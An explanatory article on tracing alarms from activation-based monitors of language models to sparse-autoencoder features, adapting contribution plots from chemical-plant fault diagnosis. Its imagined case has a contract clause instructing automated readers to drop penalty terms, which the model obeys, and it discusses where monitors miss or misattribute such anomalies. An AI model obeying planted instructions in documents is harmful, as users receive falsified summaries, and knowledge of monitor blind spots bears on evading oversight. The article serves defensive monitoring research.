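# Tracing anomalous activations in deployed AI models to specific features

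## What does it mean to explain an alarm from inside a model?

Anomaly attribution in a language model means finding which parts of the model's internal state set off a monitoring alarm. An operator can record the numbers a model computes while it works on a request, compare them with those it computes on ordinary requests, and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than some limit. The comparison yields a single score, which can show that something inside the model is unusual but not what it is. Engineers who monitor chemical plants have had the same problem with their sensors for decades, and some of the vocabulary comes from them.

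### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called an activation. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran monitors on six models, and in some of them an activation holds about 4,096 numbers. A single number seldom has a meaning that a person could name. The same number might rise on legal French, rhyming verse and bank account numbers. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a model has to represent more properties than it has numbers, so the properties share them.

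A feature is a direction in activation space (or sometimes a single unit) that represents one property of the input or of the model's processing. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, for which a model might use features for Shakespeare, literature and nature. The strength of the Shakespeare feature on a given token is how far the token's activation extends along the Shakespeare direction.

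Researchers look for such directions by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activations. Its first half, the encoder, rewrites the 4,096 numbers as a much longer list, 16,384 in the models just mentioned, in which nearly every entry is zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activation from that list. Training lowers the sum

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

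where x is the activation, x̂ is the decoder's copy of it, the z's are the feature strengths, and λ sets the price of using them. The first term favours an accurate copy and the second a short list of active features. In the models with 16,384 features, Chen and colleagues count about 100 active ones on an average input, few enough for a person to read through.

Researchers name the features afterwards. They collect the passages on which a feature is active and ask another language model what the passages have in common, as Hussein and colleagues describe, so a label is a guess from examples and can be wrong. The dictionary of features also doesn't cover everything, because the decoder's copy is inexact and the remainder x − x̂ belongs to no feature. Chen and colleagues use the size of a remainder of this kind as one of their anomaly scores, so an alarm can come from something for which the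 autoencoder has no feature.

### The trusted set and the score

To identify unusual activations, an operator needs a record of usual ones. These come from a trusted set, a collection of examples on which the operator assumes that the model behaves normally. Chen and colleagues pooled about 206,000 examples for each model from general question-and-instruction data and the safe portions of several benchmarks. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used a quite narrow trusted set in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They were testing mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model seems to have produced by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look fine. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt carried a name from an "Alice" group and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it carried one from a "Bob" group. Their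 trusted set held only easy questions with Alice-like names.

An anomaly score is a number for how far an activation lies from the trusted set. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance d, which scales the distance from the trusted average by the variances and correlations of the trusted set:

d² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here m is the average trusted activation and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For example, two numbers might each have average 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. A reading of (2, 2) then gives a d² of about 4, while (2, −2) gives 80, although both readings are the same ordinary distance from the average and each number is only two standard deviations out. The second reading is unusual because the numbers moved in opposite directions, and either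 one could be the one that went wrong.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random anomaly above a random normal case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC averages over every possible alarm limit, but an operator has to pick one, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many anomalies at that limit. On the model LLaMA3-8B, Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.913 for a plain Mahalanobis detector. With the limit set so that 5 percent of safe examples raised a false alarm, it caught 41 percent of the unsafe ones.

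### An imagined alarm

Suppose a law firm uses a language model to summarise contracts, and the company running the model monitors it. After each reply, the monitor takes the last token's activation at layer 20 and computes d² against 200,000 earlier, trusted summaries. Over those summaries d² averages about 4,096, which is how many numbers the activation contains. The company sets its alarm at 5,000, which one trusted summary in a hundred exceeds. Then a reply scores 6,900, though it reads well and lists the parties, the term and the price.

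The investigator can find out where the alarm arose. A model on live traffic processes many requests in the same pass. Their tokens are rows in one large table, and the request that a given row belongs to can change at each step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library that maps each row back to its request and token position, so an alarm can include a request number, a layer and a place in the text. The library's logs record an activation's shape and number format but not its values, so an operator who wants to examine the activation later has to store it separately.

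That leaves the investigator with a score and a forty-page contract. A score of 6,900 could have any of three causes. The contract may be in Portuguese, with hardly any Portuguese in the trusted set. A bad scan may have filled page 9 with garbage characters. Or clause 14 may contain an instruction for automated readers to leave out the penalty terms, which the model has followed. Each cause needs a different remedy. The company would add Portuguese contracts to its trusted set in the first case, rescan the page in the second, and withdraw the summary and warn the law firm in the third. If the contract is in Portuguese and also contains the instruction, an investigator who notices the Portuguese first will probably close the case, and the summary will go out without the penalty terms. At 10,000 summaries a day, the chosen limit produces about a hundred alarms daily even when nothing is wrong,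 and nobody is going to read that many contracts to the end.

Suppose the investigator also has a list of features. Two are far above their trusted levels, one labeled "Portuguese text" and the other "instructions addressed to an AI". The investigator runs the autoencoder over the contract's tokens and finds that the second feature is strongest in clause 14.

### Detection, isolation, diagnosis and effect

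The investigation mixes four questions that need separate answers. The first is detection, or whether anything is unusual, which the score answers. The second is which variables are responsible for the alarm, which in a language model means which features. Process engineers call this step fault isolation, and it comes after the alarm but before anyone knows the cause. The third is diagnosis, or what the cause is. The fourth is whether the unusual feature changed what the model wrote.

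Isolation and diagnosis are easy to confuse. Engineers use "fault" to mean a symptom, a variable outside its acceptable range. *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis Part I* (Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of high temperature in a reactor, with a failed coolant pump as a possible root cause. Isolation identifies the high temperature, and diagnosis then traces it to the pump. In the contract case, the two features correspond to the temperature, and the sentence in clause 14 corresponds to the pump. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) describes finding the source of a fault as "considerably more challenging" than flagging the abnormal state.

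Isolation is useful even when diagnosis fails. In *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, Chiang and Braatz (2003) call this step fault identification. They argue that naming the variables most closely related to a fault's origin shortens recovery, because it points operators to the part of the plant where the fault probably lies. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call a set of candidates complete if it includes the true fault, and they want the set to be as small as possible. These aims conflict, because a longer list is more likely to be complete but takes longer to check. A list of forty features that ranked the instruction feature thirty-first would be complete, but of little use to someone with a hundred alarms to clear.

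The anomaly score does not measure a feature's effect on the output. In the formula for d², the terms x, m and S all describe activations, so a feature can be far out of range without changing the answer. Measuring its effect requires an intervention, or at least an estimate of one. Hussein and colleagues describe turning up a feature for cats in the autoencoder's list, decoding the altered list, and putting the result back into the model in place of the original activation, which changes the model's response. Johnston and colleagues use attribution patching, which approximates how far the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would shift if one replaced part of its activations with, for instance, their average. In the contract case, the investigator would turn down the instruction feature and see whether the penalty terms reappear in the summary. If they also reappear when the "Portuguese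 text" feature is turned down, the experiment has not distinguished between the two features.

### Anomaly detectors and trained classifiers

The imagined monitor had no example of a contract with a hidden instruction and didn't need one, because its m and S come from ordinary replies alone. Any activation far enough from the ordinary ones raises the alarm, whatever the reason. Johnston and colleagues likewise contrast anomaly detection with methods for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that somebody has trained into a model. Those methods typically assume that the trigger is a rare word or pattern in the input, an assumption that anomaly detection doesn't need.

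A trained classifier needs examples of the failure, often a great many. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Reflection AI from over a million labelled chunks of conversation. A language model labelled the chunks by answering a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy, and the classifier learned to tell harmful chunks from harmless ones by their activations. It caught 93.1 percent of harmful test chunks at a threshold that flagged at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations. Because the classifier was trained on labels for cyber misuse, the operator knows that is what an alarm is about. The alarm may be false, and it doesn't identify the features involved, but the investigator knows what to look for. An alarm from an anomaly detector doesn't indicate what kind of problem to look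 for, so isolating the features involved matters far more.

A team at Google has already added activation classifiers to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Where good labels exist, these classifiers also work better than detectors fitted only to safe data. On the five larger models that Chen and colleagues tested, a simple classifier trained on unsafe examples reached AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.99, and the best detector fitted only to safe data scored roughly 0.04 to 0.08 lower. The argument for using safe-data detectors anyway is that labels cover only the attacks and harms somebody has thought to collect, and new ones keep appearing.

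A second drawback, which directly affects explanation, is that "unusual" includes everything harmless that the trusted set happens to lack. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of unfamiliar harmless text, the AUROC of one detector dropped to between 0.27 and 0.75 across the six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, so a random harmless example outscored a random unsafe one more often than not. A correction fitted to 1 percent of the unsafe data and 1 percent of the unfamiliar harmless data raised that detector's AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model. But the correction uses labelled examples of the failure, which an anomaly detector was supposed to do without. An operator who has no such examples will get many alarms that mean only that the input is new, and has to sort them by looking at what was new.

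### Why chemical plants are a useful precedent

Process engineers work under similar conditions. Operators of a large plant may observe as many as 1,500 variables every few seconds, according to a figure cited by Venkatasubramanian and colleagues. The readings are heavily correlated, as activations are. Plants accumulate plenty of normal data but few recorded faults. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013) explain in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* that engineers design and control a plant to stay in its normal range, so it seldom produces the failures from which a classifier could learn.

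Somebody has to act on the alarm, often quickly. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues attribute about 70 percent of industrial accidents to human error, which they connect to operators being overloaded when they make decisions. They therefore want a diagnostic system to explain why it proposed some causes and not others, so that operators can check the recommendation against their own experience.

The comparison has two limits. A thermometer measures temperature whatever its label, whereas the meaning of a feature is uncertain. Plant engineers can also map which variables drive which, but a language model comes with no such map. Chiang and Braatz build their method on a map of the plant because they consider diagnosis from data alone inherently limited, especially when a fault is unknown or several occur together. Most plant engineers, though, also work without a map when they trace an alarm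 to variables. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues note that the control charts that raise the alarm provide no information about its root cause, and that by far the most popular remedy is the contribution plot, which divides the alarm among the sensors.

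## How do chemical plants trace an alarm to a sensor?

A contribution plot is a bar chart with one bar per sensor. The height of each bar shows how much of an anomaly score a formula assigns to that sensor, so the bars depend on how engineers compute the score. They usually start from principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many correlated measurements with a few numbers.

### Why one score for many sensors

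The alternative, giving each sensor its own chart and alarm limit, works badly, as Hopkins, Miller and colleagues (1995) explain in *Method of controlling a manufacturing process using multivariate analysis*, a patent held by the film manufacturer Eastman Kodak. If ten sensors vary independently and each stays within its limits 95 percent of the time, all ten stay within their limits together only 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60 percent. About four in ten sets of readings from a healthy plant would therefore set off at least one alarm, and operators would soon stop trusting the charts. Separate charts also miss readings that are unusual only in combination.

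### A model of normal operation

PCA needs a table of readings from normal operation, with a column for each sensor and a row for each moment or batch. Engineers subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that a temperature in degrees and a pressure in bars count equally. They compute the covariance matrix of the scaled table and find its eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions, ranked by their eigenvalues, which are the variances of the normal data along each direction.

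If the sensors are strongly correlated, a few directions account for most of the variation. The engineer keeps those few, which are the principal components, and has to decide how many to keep. One popular rule in the Kodak patent is to keep enough of them to explain 95 percent of the total variability. The kept directions span the model subspace, which contains the patterns in which the sensors normally move together. The discarded directions span the residual subspace, in which normal readings hardly vary. Any new reading x, once scaled, splits into a part in each:

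x = x̂ + x̃, where x̂ = PPᵀx and x̃ = P̃P̃ᵀx

The columns of P are the kept directions, and those of P̃ are the discarded ones. The vector x̂ is the model's reconstruction of the reading, and x̃ is the reconstruction error.

A tank might have three thermometers, with a correlation of 0.9 between each pair in normal operation. The leading component is the direction in which all three rise and fall by the same amount. It has a variance of 2.8 out of a total of 3, so the engineer keeps it and discards the other two components, which have a variance of 0.1 each. The model's copy of a reading then replaces each thermometer's value with the average of the three, and the residual is each value minus that average. If the thermometers read 4, 1 and 1, in standard deviations above normal, the average is 2, so the copy is (2, 2, 2) and the residual is (2, −1, −1).

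### SPE, T² and their limits

Plants usually monitor two statistics. The squared prediction error (SPE) is the squared length of the residual, which for the thermometers is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Hotelling's T² measures how far the reading lies from the normal average within the model subspace:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_l²/λ_l

Here l is the number of kept components, t₁ is the reading's coordinate along the leading component, and λ₁ is the normal variance along it. T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance computed on only the kept components. Hopkins and colleagues leave out the other components so that T² responds to real changes in the process and not to noise. For the thermometers, t₁² is 12 and T² is 12/2.8, or about 4.3.

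Whether 6 and 4.3 are large depends on the control limits. Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, take the limit for T² from the chi-squared distribution with l degrees of freedom, which describes the sum of l squared, independent, normally distributed numbers. At 99 percent confidence and with one component, the limit is about 6.6. For SPE they use a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom, multiplied by a factor g, and compute both from the discarded eigenvalues:

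g = θ₂/θ₁ and h = θ₁²/θ₂

where θ₁ is the sum of those eigenvalues and θ₂ the sum of their squares. With two discarded eigenvalues of 0.1, g is 0.1, h is 2, and the limit is about 0.92. The thermometers' SPE is more than six times its limit, while their T² is normal.

Comparing T² and SPE helps an investigator even before drawing a contribution plot. Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, explain that if only T² is too high, the model still holds but the process is too far from the model's centre. A high SPE means that something the model does not describe has happened, presumably because it never occurred in the normal data. In the tank, unusually hot liquid would raise all three thermometer readings together and increase T², while one thermometer that disagreed with the others would mainly increase SPE.

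Engineers have other ways to set the limits. Westerhuis and colleagues calculate the T² limit from the F-distribution, which allows for the error in estimating a model from limited data. With the three components and 48 normal batches in their example, this raises the 99 percent limit from 11.3 to about 13.6. In *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models*, Forcina, Lepore and Paynabar (2026) hold back part of the normal data, draw many random sequences from it, and adjust the limits until the average number of observations before a false alarm reaches a chosen value.

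A plant can also merge the two statistics. The combined index φ divides each by its own limit and adds the results:

φ = SPE/δ² + T²/τ²

where δ² is the limit for SPE and τ² the limit for T². The thermometers score 7.2 on this index, against a limit of about 1.4. Alcala and Qin compared all three on 2,000 simulated faults, each in one of six sensors. SPE caught 78.4 percent of them, the combined index 76.5 percent, and T² only 25.7 percent.

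SPE, T² and the combined index share one general form, index = xᵀMx, and differ only in the matrix M:

- for SPE, M = P̃P̃ᵀ
- for T², M = PΛ⁻¹Pᵀ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of kept eigenvalues
- for the combined index, M = P̃P̃ᵀ/δ² + PΛ⁻¹Pᵀ/τ²

A formula that divides xᵀMx among the sensors therefore works for all three.

### Where contribution plots came from

By the early 1990s engineers could compute these statistics but had no good way to tell which sensors were responsible for a high value. Miller, Swanson and Heckler (1998), in *Contribution plots*, called this gap the "missing link" in multivariate quality control. They had presented their solution at a conference in 1993, and Miller and Swanson were among the inventors on the Kodak patent, filed that December.

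The patent's method traces a T² alarm to a sensor in two steps. The computer first finds the component that adds the most to T². It then splits the reading's coordinate along that component into one term per sensor. Each term is the sensor's reading multiplied by its loading, which is the sensor's weight in the component. Earlier practice was to look for the largest loadings, but Hopkins and colleagues point out that this would miss a sensor with a modest loading and a very abnormal reading.

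In one example, Kodak made photographic emulsion by running silver nitrate and salt solutions into a heated kettle. Engineers built a model with ten components from 230 batches and 27 variables, then examined the batch with the highest T². Two components stood out, and six variables stood out within the leading one. These included the silver concentration early in the batch, the variation in salt flow later on, and the final silver concentration. The engineers concluded that the silver concentration had gone wrong in the first phase and that extra salt had been added in the second phase to compensate, but not enough to correct it. The plot identified the six variables, which people who knew the process then interpreted. The patent also describes a library of bar patterns from past failures. If a new pattern matches that of a failure known to ruin the product, the computer aborts the batch.

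MacGregor, Jaeckle and colleagues (1994) developed similar methods and demonstrated them on a simulated reactor for low-density polyethylene. According to Westerhuis and colleagues, Paul Nomikos then divided T² among the sensors directly, without choosing a component first. Westerhuis and colleagues extended the method to models with correlated components and gave every bar its own control limit. Some sensors have large residuals even in normal operation, so the tallest bar may not be the most unusual. For T², they set each limit at the average contribution in normal batches plus three standard deviations. They say these limits help to spot high contributions but do not test statistical significance.

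Westerhuis and colleagues tested their contribution plots on a simulated process for making styrene-butadiene rubber, in which an impurity entered the reactor halfway through a batch. When SPE first crossed its limit, the high bars were for the temperatures of the reactor, the cooling water and the reactor jacket. The recorded curves showed that the reactor cooled briefly and the cooling system then ran warmer than usual to compensate. The feed temperature had not dropped, so the cause had to be in the reactor itself, and an impurity that slowed the reaction would fit. They recommend checking the curves after every contribution plot, partly because engineers and operators find it reassuring to see the fault in the original measurements.

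Alcala and Qin wrote that by 2008 many authors had adopted contribution plots as the "default" method, although nobody had rigorously analysed whether the plots identify the right variable. Much of their popularity comes from convenience. Nomikos and MacGregor (1995), in *Multi-way partial least squares in monitoring batch processes*, needed only a database of past successful batches to build their monitor, and a contribution plot requires no other data. It reuses the model that raised the alarm, so a plant can have one on the first day of monitoring, before it has recorded any faults. Standard software also draws the plots, and SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* documents them for both SPE and T².

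### Three formulas for a contribution

The score xᵀMx contains products of different sensors' readings, such as x₁x₂, and no rule of mathematics settles how much of such a product belongs to sensor 1 and how much to sensor 2. Researchers therefore proposed a variety of formulas. In 2011 Alcala and Qin, in *Analysis and generalization of fault diagnosis methods for process monitoring*, showed that five existing methods were special cases of three general ones. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues present the three as complete decomposition, partial decomposition and reconstruction-based contribution (RBC). For the thermometers, which read 4, 1 and 1 and have an SPE of 6, they give these results:

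| Formula | Thermometer 1 | Thermometer 2 | Thermometer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete decomposition | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Partial decomposition | 8 | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| RBC | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 |

All three give thermometer 1 the tallest bar. They also give bars to the two thermometers that agree with each other, an effect called smearing.

In the formulas below, ξᵢ is the direction of sensor i, a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Complete decomposition is

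CDᵢ = (ξᵢᵀM^½x)²

where M^½ is the matrix that yields M when multiplied by itself. For SPE this is simply the square of the sensor's residual, so it measures how badly the model reproduces that sensor. Squares cannot be negative, and these add up to the score.

Partial decomposition multiplies the sensor's own reading by a weighted sum of all the readings:

PDᵢ = (xᵀMξᵢ)(ξᵢᵀx)

This amounts to splitting every product term equally between its two sensors. For SPE, each sensor's contribution is its reading times its residual. The contributions add up to the score, and a sensor exactly at its normal average gets zero, however odd the other readings are. A contribution can also be negative. Thermometer 2 reads 1, which is above normal, but the model's copy has it at 2, so its reading and residual have opposite signs. Westerhuis and colleagues don't treat negative contributions as special, since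 they only make the other contributions higher. Here, thermometer 1 contributes 8 out of a total of 6, which makes little sense as a percentage.

RBC measures how far the score would fall if one sensor had the most favourable reading possible. Alcala and Qin subtract an unknown amount f from sensor i, leave the other sensors alone, and look for the f that makes the score as small as possible. The answer is

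f = ξᵢᵀMx / ξᵢᵀMξᵢ

and the resulting drop in the score is

RBCᵢ = (ξᵢᵀMx)² / ξᵢᵀMξᵢ

For thermometer 1, the best value is 1, which matches the other two. SPE falls from 6 to 0, so the contribution is 6. For thermometer 2, the best value is 2.5, halfway between the other readings of 4 and 1. SPE falls only to 4.5, so the contribution is 1.5. An RBC is never negative, because the search can always leave the reading unchanged. RBCs don't necessarily add up to the score, because each comes from a separate experiment in which all the other sensors keep their original readings. An RBC of 6 on a score of 6 means that changing this one sensor's reading could remove the whole anomaly, though changing another sensor's might too.

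Alcala and Qin also note that ξᵢ can be any direction in the space of measurements, not just a single sensor. It can be the pattern that a known process fault produces, or a group of directions for several sensors at once. This matters for language models because their features are usually directions too.

### Contribution plots in current research

Engineers have replaced many of the methods used with T² and SPE since the 1990s, but they still explain the alarms with contributions. Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2026) use kernel PCA, a version of PCA that can represent curved relationships between sensors, in *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation*. They tested it on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant with 21 predefined faults. In a sample taken 80 minutes after one fault began, three variables stood out in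 the T² contributions, and one of them also stood out in the SPE contributions.

Kernel PCA has settings that engineers must estimate from data, and different plausible settings give different contribution plots. Duma and colleagues therefore recomputed the contributions under many settings and drew an uncertainty band on each bar. The bands were wider for SPE than for T², and wider on large bars, which an investigator would look at first, than on small ones.

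The number of components also affects the bars. In *An Adaptive Multivariate Functional Control Chart*, Centofanti, Lepore and Palumbo (2025) report that engineers working with whole curves of measurements usually keep enough components to explain 70 to 90 percent of the variability. They argue that a number of components that describes normal data well may be poor for detecting faults, so they compute T² contributions for many numbers of components and combine the results. In simulations, this identified the altered variables far more reliably than standard T² and SPE contributions with the number fixed in advance. They also applied the method to spot welding in car manufacturing. They point out that an alarm can go off without any single contribution exceeding its own limit, in which case the procedure identifies no variable.

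Forcina and colleagues monitor the relationship between a diesel engine's air/fuel ratio and its other variables. After an alarm, they compute each variable's contribution to whichever statistic, T² or SPE, crossed its limit, and flag the contributions that are high compared with normal operation. They use a partial decomposition for T² and a complete one for SPE, so only the T² contributions can be negative.

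## Why do contribution plots blame the wrong variable?

A PCA model reconstructs each sensor's reading from the readings of all the sensors. When one sensor fails, its bad reading also changes the reconstructed readings of the healthy sensors, so the contribution plot assigns part of the alarm to them. This effect, called smearing, can give a healthy sensor the tallest bar in the plot.

### The first report of smearing

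Westerhuis and colleagues were the first to report the effect, in the same 2000 article that gave every bar its own control limit. They took three highly correlated measurements from an industrial batch process: heating jacket temperature, heating coil temperature, and heat supply pressure. They fitted a two-component model to 45 normal batches and then made up a faulty batch. All three measurements followed their average course until halfway through the batch, when the jacket temperature and the pressure jumped while the coil temperature stayed exactly on its average.

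The coil temperature had large residuals anyway. Residuals appeared even in the first half of the batch, before anything had gone wrong, because the model compressed the whole batch into two numbers and rebuilt every moment from them.

Westerhuis and colleagues were able to remove the smearing over time by recalculating the residuals as each reading arrived, filling in the rest of the batch on the assumption that the current deviations would persist. The residuals in the first half disappeared, but the coil temperature's residuals in the second half remained. They concluded that this approach can't remove smearing from one variable to another, and they told engineers to interpret SPE contributions with care. They also warned against trusting anything after the first high residuals, because the model no longer describes the process from that point.

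### How a fault reaches a healthy sensor's bar

Three sensors are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that in normal operation sensor 1 falls when the other two rise, with a correlation of −0.92 with sensor 2 and −0.89 with sensor 3, while sensors 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.77 with each other. Two principal components then explain 98 percent of the normal variation, so an engineer who wants at least 95 percent keeps both. That leaves one residual direction:

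p̃ = (0.8, 0.48, 0.36)

The normal variance along this direction is 0.05, so the sum 0.8x₁ + 0.48x₂ + 0.36x₃ stays close to zero while the plant is healthy. SPE is the square of this sum, and its 99 percent limit is about 0.33.

Now sensor 3 fails and reads 5 standard deviations too high, while sensors 1 and 2 stay at their averages. The reading is (0, 0, 5), the sum is 1.8, and SPE is 3.24, roughly ten times its limit. Each sensor's residual is the sum multiplied by that sensor's entry in p̃. The residuals are (1.44, 0.86, 0.65), so the faulty sensor has the smallest one.

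The model's copy of the reading is (−1.44, −0.86, 4.35). It reproduces most of sensor 3's false reading and shifts the values for the two healthy sensors to fit. Because sensor 1 normally falls when sensor 3 rises, its copied value is below average, so its normal reading of 0 counts as an error of 1.44.

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues derived the general form. For any number of sensors, the residual of sensor i is a weighted sum of all the readings:

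x̃ᵢ = αᵢxᵢ + (the sum of γᵢⱼxⱼ over every other sensor j)

The weights come from the loadings in the l kept components:

αᵢ = 1 − (pᵢ₁² + … + pᵢₗ²) and γᵢⱼ = −(pᵢ₁pⱼ₁ + … + pᵢₗpⱼₗ)

Here pᵢ₁ is the loading of sensor i in the leading component. In the example, the residuals of sensors 1 and 3 are

x̃₁ = 0.64x₁ + 0.384x₂ + 0.288x₃

x̃₃ = 0.288x₁ + 0.173x₂ + 0.130x₃

An error in sensor 3 therefore moves sensor 1's residual more than twice as far as its own.

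All three contribution formulas for SPE contain this weighted sum. Complete decomposition squares it, partial decomposition multiplies it by xᵢ, and reconstruction-based contribution (RBC) squares it and divides by αᵢ. The formulas for T² have the same structure, except that each product of loadings is also divided by the component's eigenvalue or its square root. Switching formulas therefore doesn't remove the other sensors' readings from the calculation.

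The size of γᵢⱼ depends on how sensors i and j behaved in the normal data. Correlated sensors have similar loadings, so if the engineer has chosen a sensible number of components, the products in γᵢⱼ tend to add up instead of cancelling. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues explain that a plot of the measurements at the time of the alarm shows increases only in the sensors the fault affected, whereas a contribution plot also shows increases in the sensors that usually move with those sensors. They attribute this to PCA, which models correlation rather than causation.

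### One faulty sensor and three different plots

For the reading (0, 0, 5), the formulas divide the SPE of 3.24 as follows:

| Formula | Sensor 1 (healthy) | Sensor 2 (healthy) | Sensor 3 (faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete decomposition | 2.07 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Partial decomposition | 0 | 0 | 3.24 |
| RBC | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

Under complete decomposition, sensor 1 has the tallest bar and the sensor that failed has the shortest. A bigger fault doesn't change the ranking, since an error of 50 instead of 5 multiplies every bar by 100. The plot has the same shape for every fault because, with a single residual direction, each bar is SPE times the square of the sensor's entry in p̃. Sensor 1 therefore always gets 64 percent of the total. Alcala and Qin used this case in 2008 to prove that complete decomposition can misidentify a lone faulty sensor at any fault size.

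Engineers still use contributions of this kind. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, divided a model's reconstruction loss among the variables of the Tennessee Eastman Process, the simulated plant that Duma and colleagues also used. If the loss is the usual squared error, this is complete decomposition of SPE with a different model. In the one fault they show, a change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, the flow of cooling water had by far the tallest bar, which would have sent an operator to the right part of the plant. They measured how often their methods detected and classified faults, but not how often the tallest bar belonged to the right variable, so their only evidence for the contributions is this one plot.

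Partial decomposition is correct in the table because it multiplies each residual by the sensor's own reading, and the healthy sensors read exactly 0. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues credit Alcala and Qin with proving that this always works when only one sensor is faulty and all the others are at their averages, but real sensors seldom are. Suppose the plant is running at (2, −1.9, −1.91), an ordinary state where the weighted sum is almost exactly zero. Sensor 3 then develops the same error of 5 and reads 3.09. SPE and the residuals are the same as before, but the partial contributions are now 2.88, −1.64 and 2.00. Healthy sensor 1 has the tallest bar only because it happened to be two standard deviations above its average when sensor 3 failed.

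RBC gives all three sensors the same score because changing any one sensor's reading could bring SPE to zero. Sensor 3 could read 0 instead of 5, sensor 1 could read −2.25, or sensor 2 could read −3.75. Any one of these changes brings the weighted sum back to zero, and SPE depends only on that sum. *On the use of reconstruction-based contribution for fault diagnosis* (Ji, He and Zhou, 2016) points out that RBC becomes invalid for this reason whenever the residual subspace has only one dimension. The same happens to RBCs for T² if the engineer keeps only one component, as in the tank with three thermometers.

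### What RBC guarantees

Alcala and Qin proved that RBC never ranks a lone faulty sensor below a healthy one, under a strict assumption. Sensor j has an error of size f, and every other sensor reads exactly its average, so that x = fξⱼ. Then for every other sensor i,

RBCⱼ ≥ RBCᵢ

This holds for SPE, T² and the combined index. Resetting the faulty sensor to its average puts every sensor at its average and brings the score to zero, so the faulty sensor's RBC equals the entire score. Resetting a healthy sensor cannot remove more than that, because none of these scores can be negative.

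Alcala and Qin's own proof uses the matrix M in the general score xᵀMx. Write mᵢⱼ for its entry in row i and column j. For this fault, the two contributions are

RBCⱼ = mⱼⱼf² and RBCᵢ = mᵢⱼ²f²/mᵢᵢ

Since xᵀMx is never negative, M is positive semidefinite, and so is the 2-by-2 block of M that belongs to sensors i and j. The determinant of such a block cannot be negative:

mᵢᵢmⱼⱼ − mᵢⱼ² ≥ 0

Dividing by mᵢᵢ and multiplying by f² gives the theorem. For SPE, complete decomposition would instead need mⱼⱼ² ≥ mᵢⱼ², and nothing ensures that. The condition fails in the example, where m₃₃ is 0.130 and m₁₃ is 0.288.

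The theorem guarantees only that the faulty sensor's RBC is at least as large as any other sensor's, which permits the tie in the table. There the determinant is exactly zero, because 0.64 × 0.1296 equals 0.288². The inequality is strict for the combined index because that index measures deviations both inside and outside the model subspace, so only the average reading has a score of zero. For the three sensors, the combined index gives RBCs of about 9.9, 2.5 and 16.6, and the faulty sensor, sensor 3, stands out. But sensor 1 is healthy and its bar is still more than half as tall as sensor 3's. The theorem concerns only the ranking, and Alcala and Qin acknowledge that RBC smears too.

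The assumption matters more in practice than the ties do. A real reading mixes the fault with the plant's ordinary variation. Alcala and Qin note that their theorem also covers very large faults, next to which ordinary variation is negligible. For a modest fault, ordinary variation can change the ranking. The theorem also covers only one faulty sensor, while a fault in the process itself, such as a failed coolant pump, usually changes several measurements.

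### How often the tallest bar is right

To see what happens with modest faults, Alcala and Qin used the same 2,000 simulated faults on which they compared how often the three scores raise an alarm. Three hidden random variables drove the six sensors, and each sensor also had some noise of its own. They fitted a PCA model to 1,000 normal samples, then made each faulty sample by adding an error of random size between 0 and 5 to one sensor. They counted a diagnosis as correct if the faulty sensor had the largest contribution. For the faults that SPE detected, the percentages of correct diagnoses were:

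| Score divided among the sensors | Complete decomposition | RBC |
|---|---|---|
| SPE | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| T² | 46.8 | 57.6 |
| Combined index | 95.3 | 97.9 |

RBC is better in every row. For SPE, it more than halves the errors, though it still picks a healthy sensor for about one fault in eleven. The choice of score can matter more than the choice of formula. Complete decomposition of the combined index did better than RBC of SPE, even though only the latter has a guarantee.

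A plant can use one score to raise the alarm and divide another among the variables, and the results depend on both choices. For the faults that T² detected, complete decomposition of SPE was correct 60.7 percent of the time and RBC of SPE 91.1 percent. Both formulas were correct every time when applied to the combined index, but T² detected only about a quarter of the 2,000 faults.

These were favourable conditions for any method. There were only six sensors, exactly one was faulty, and the normal data came from a linear process of the kind PCA describes well.

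### Two faults at once

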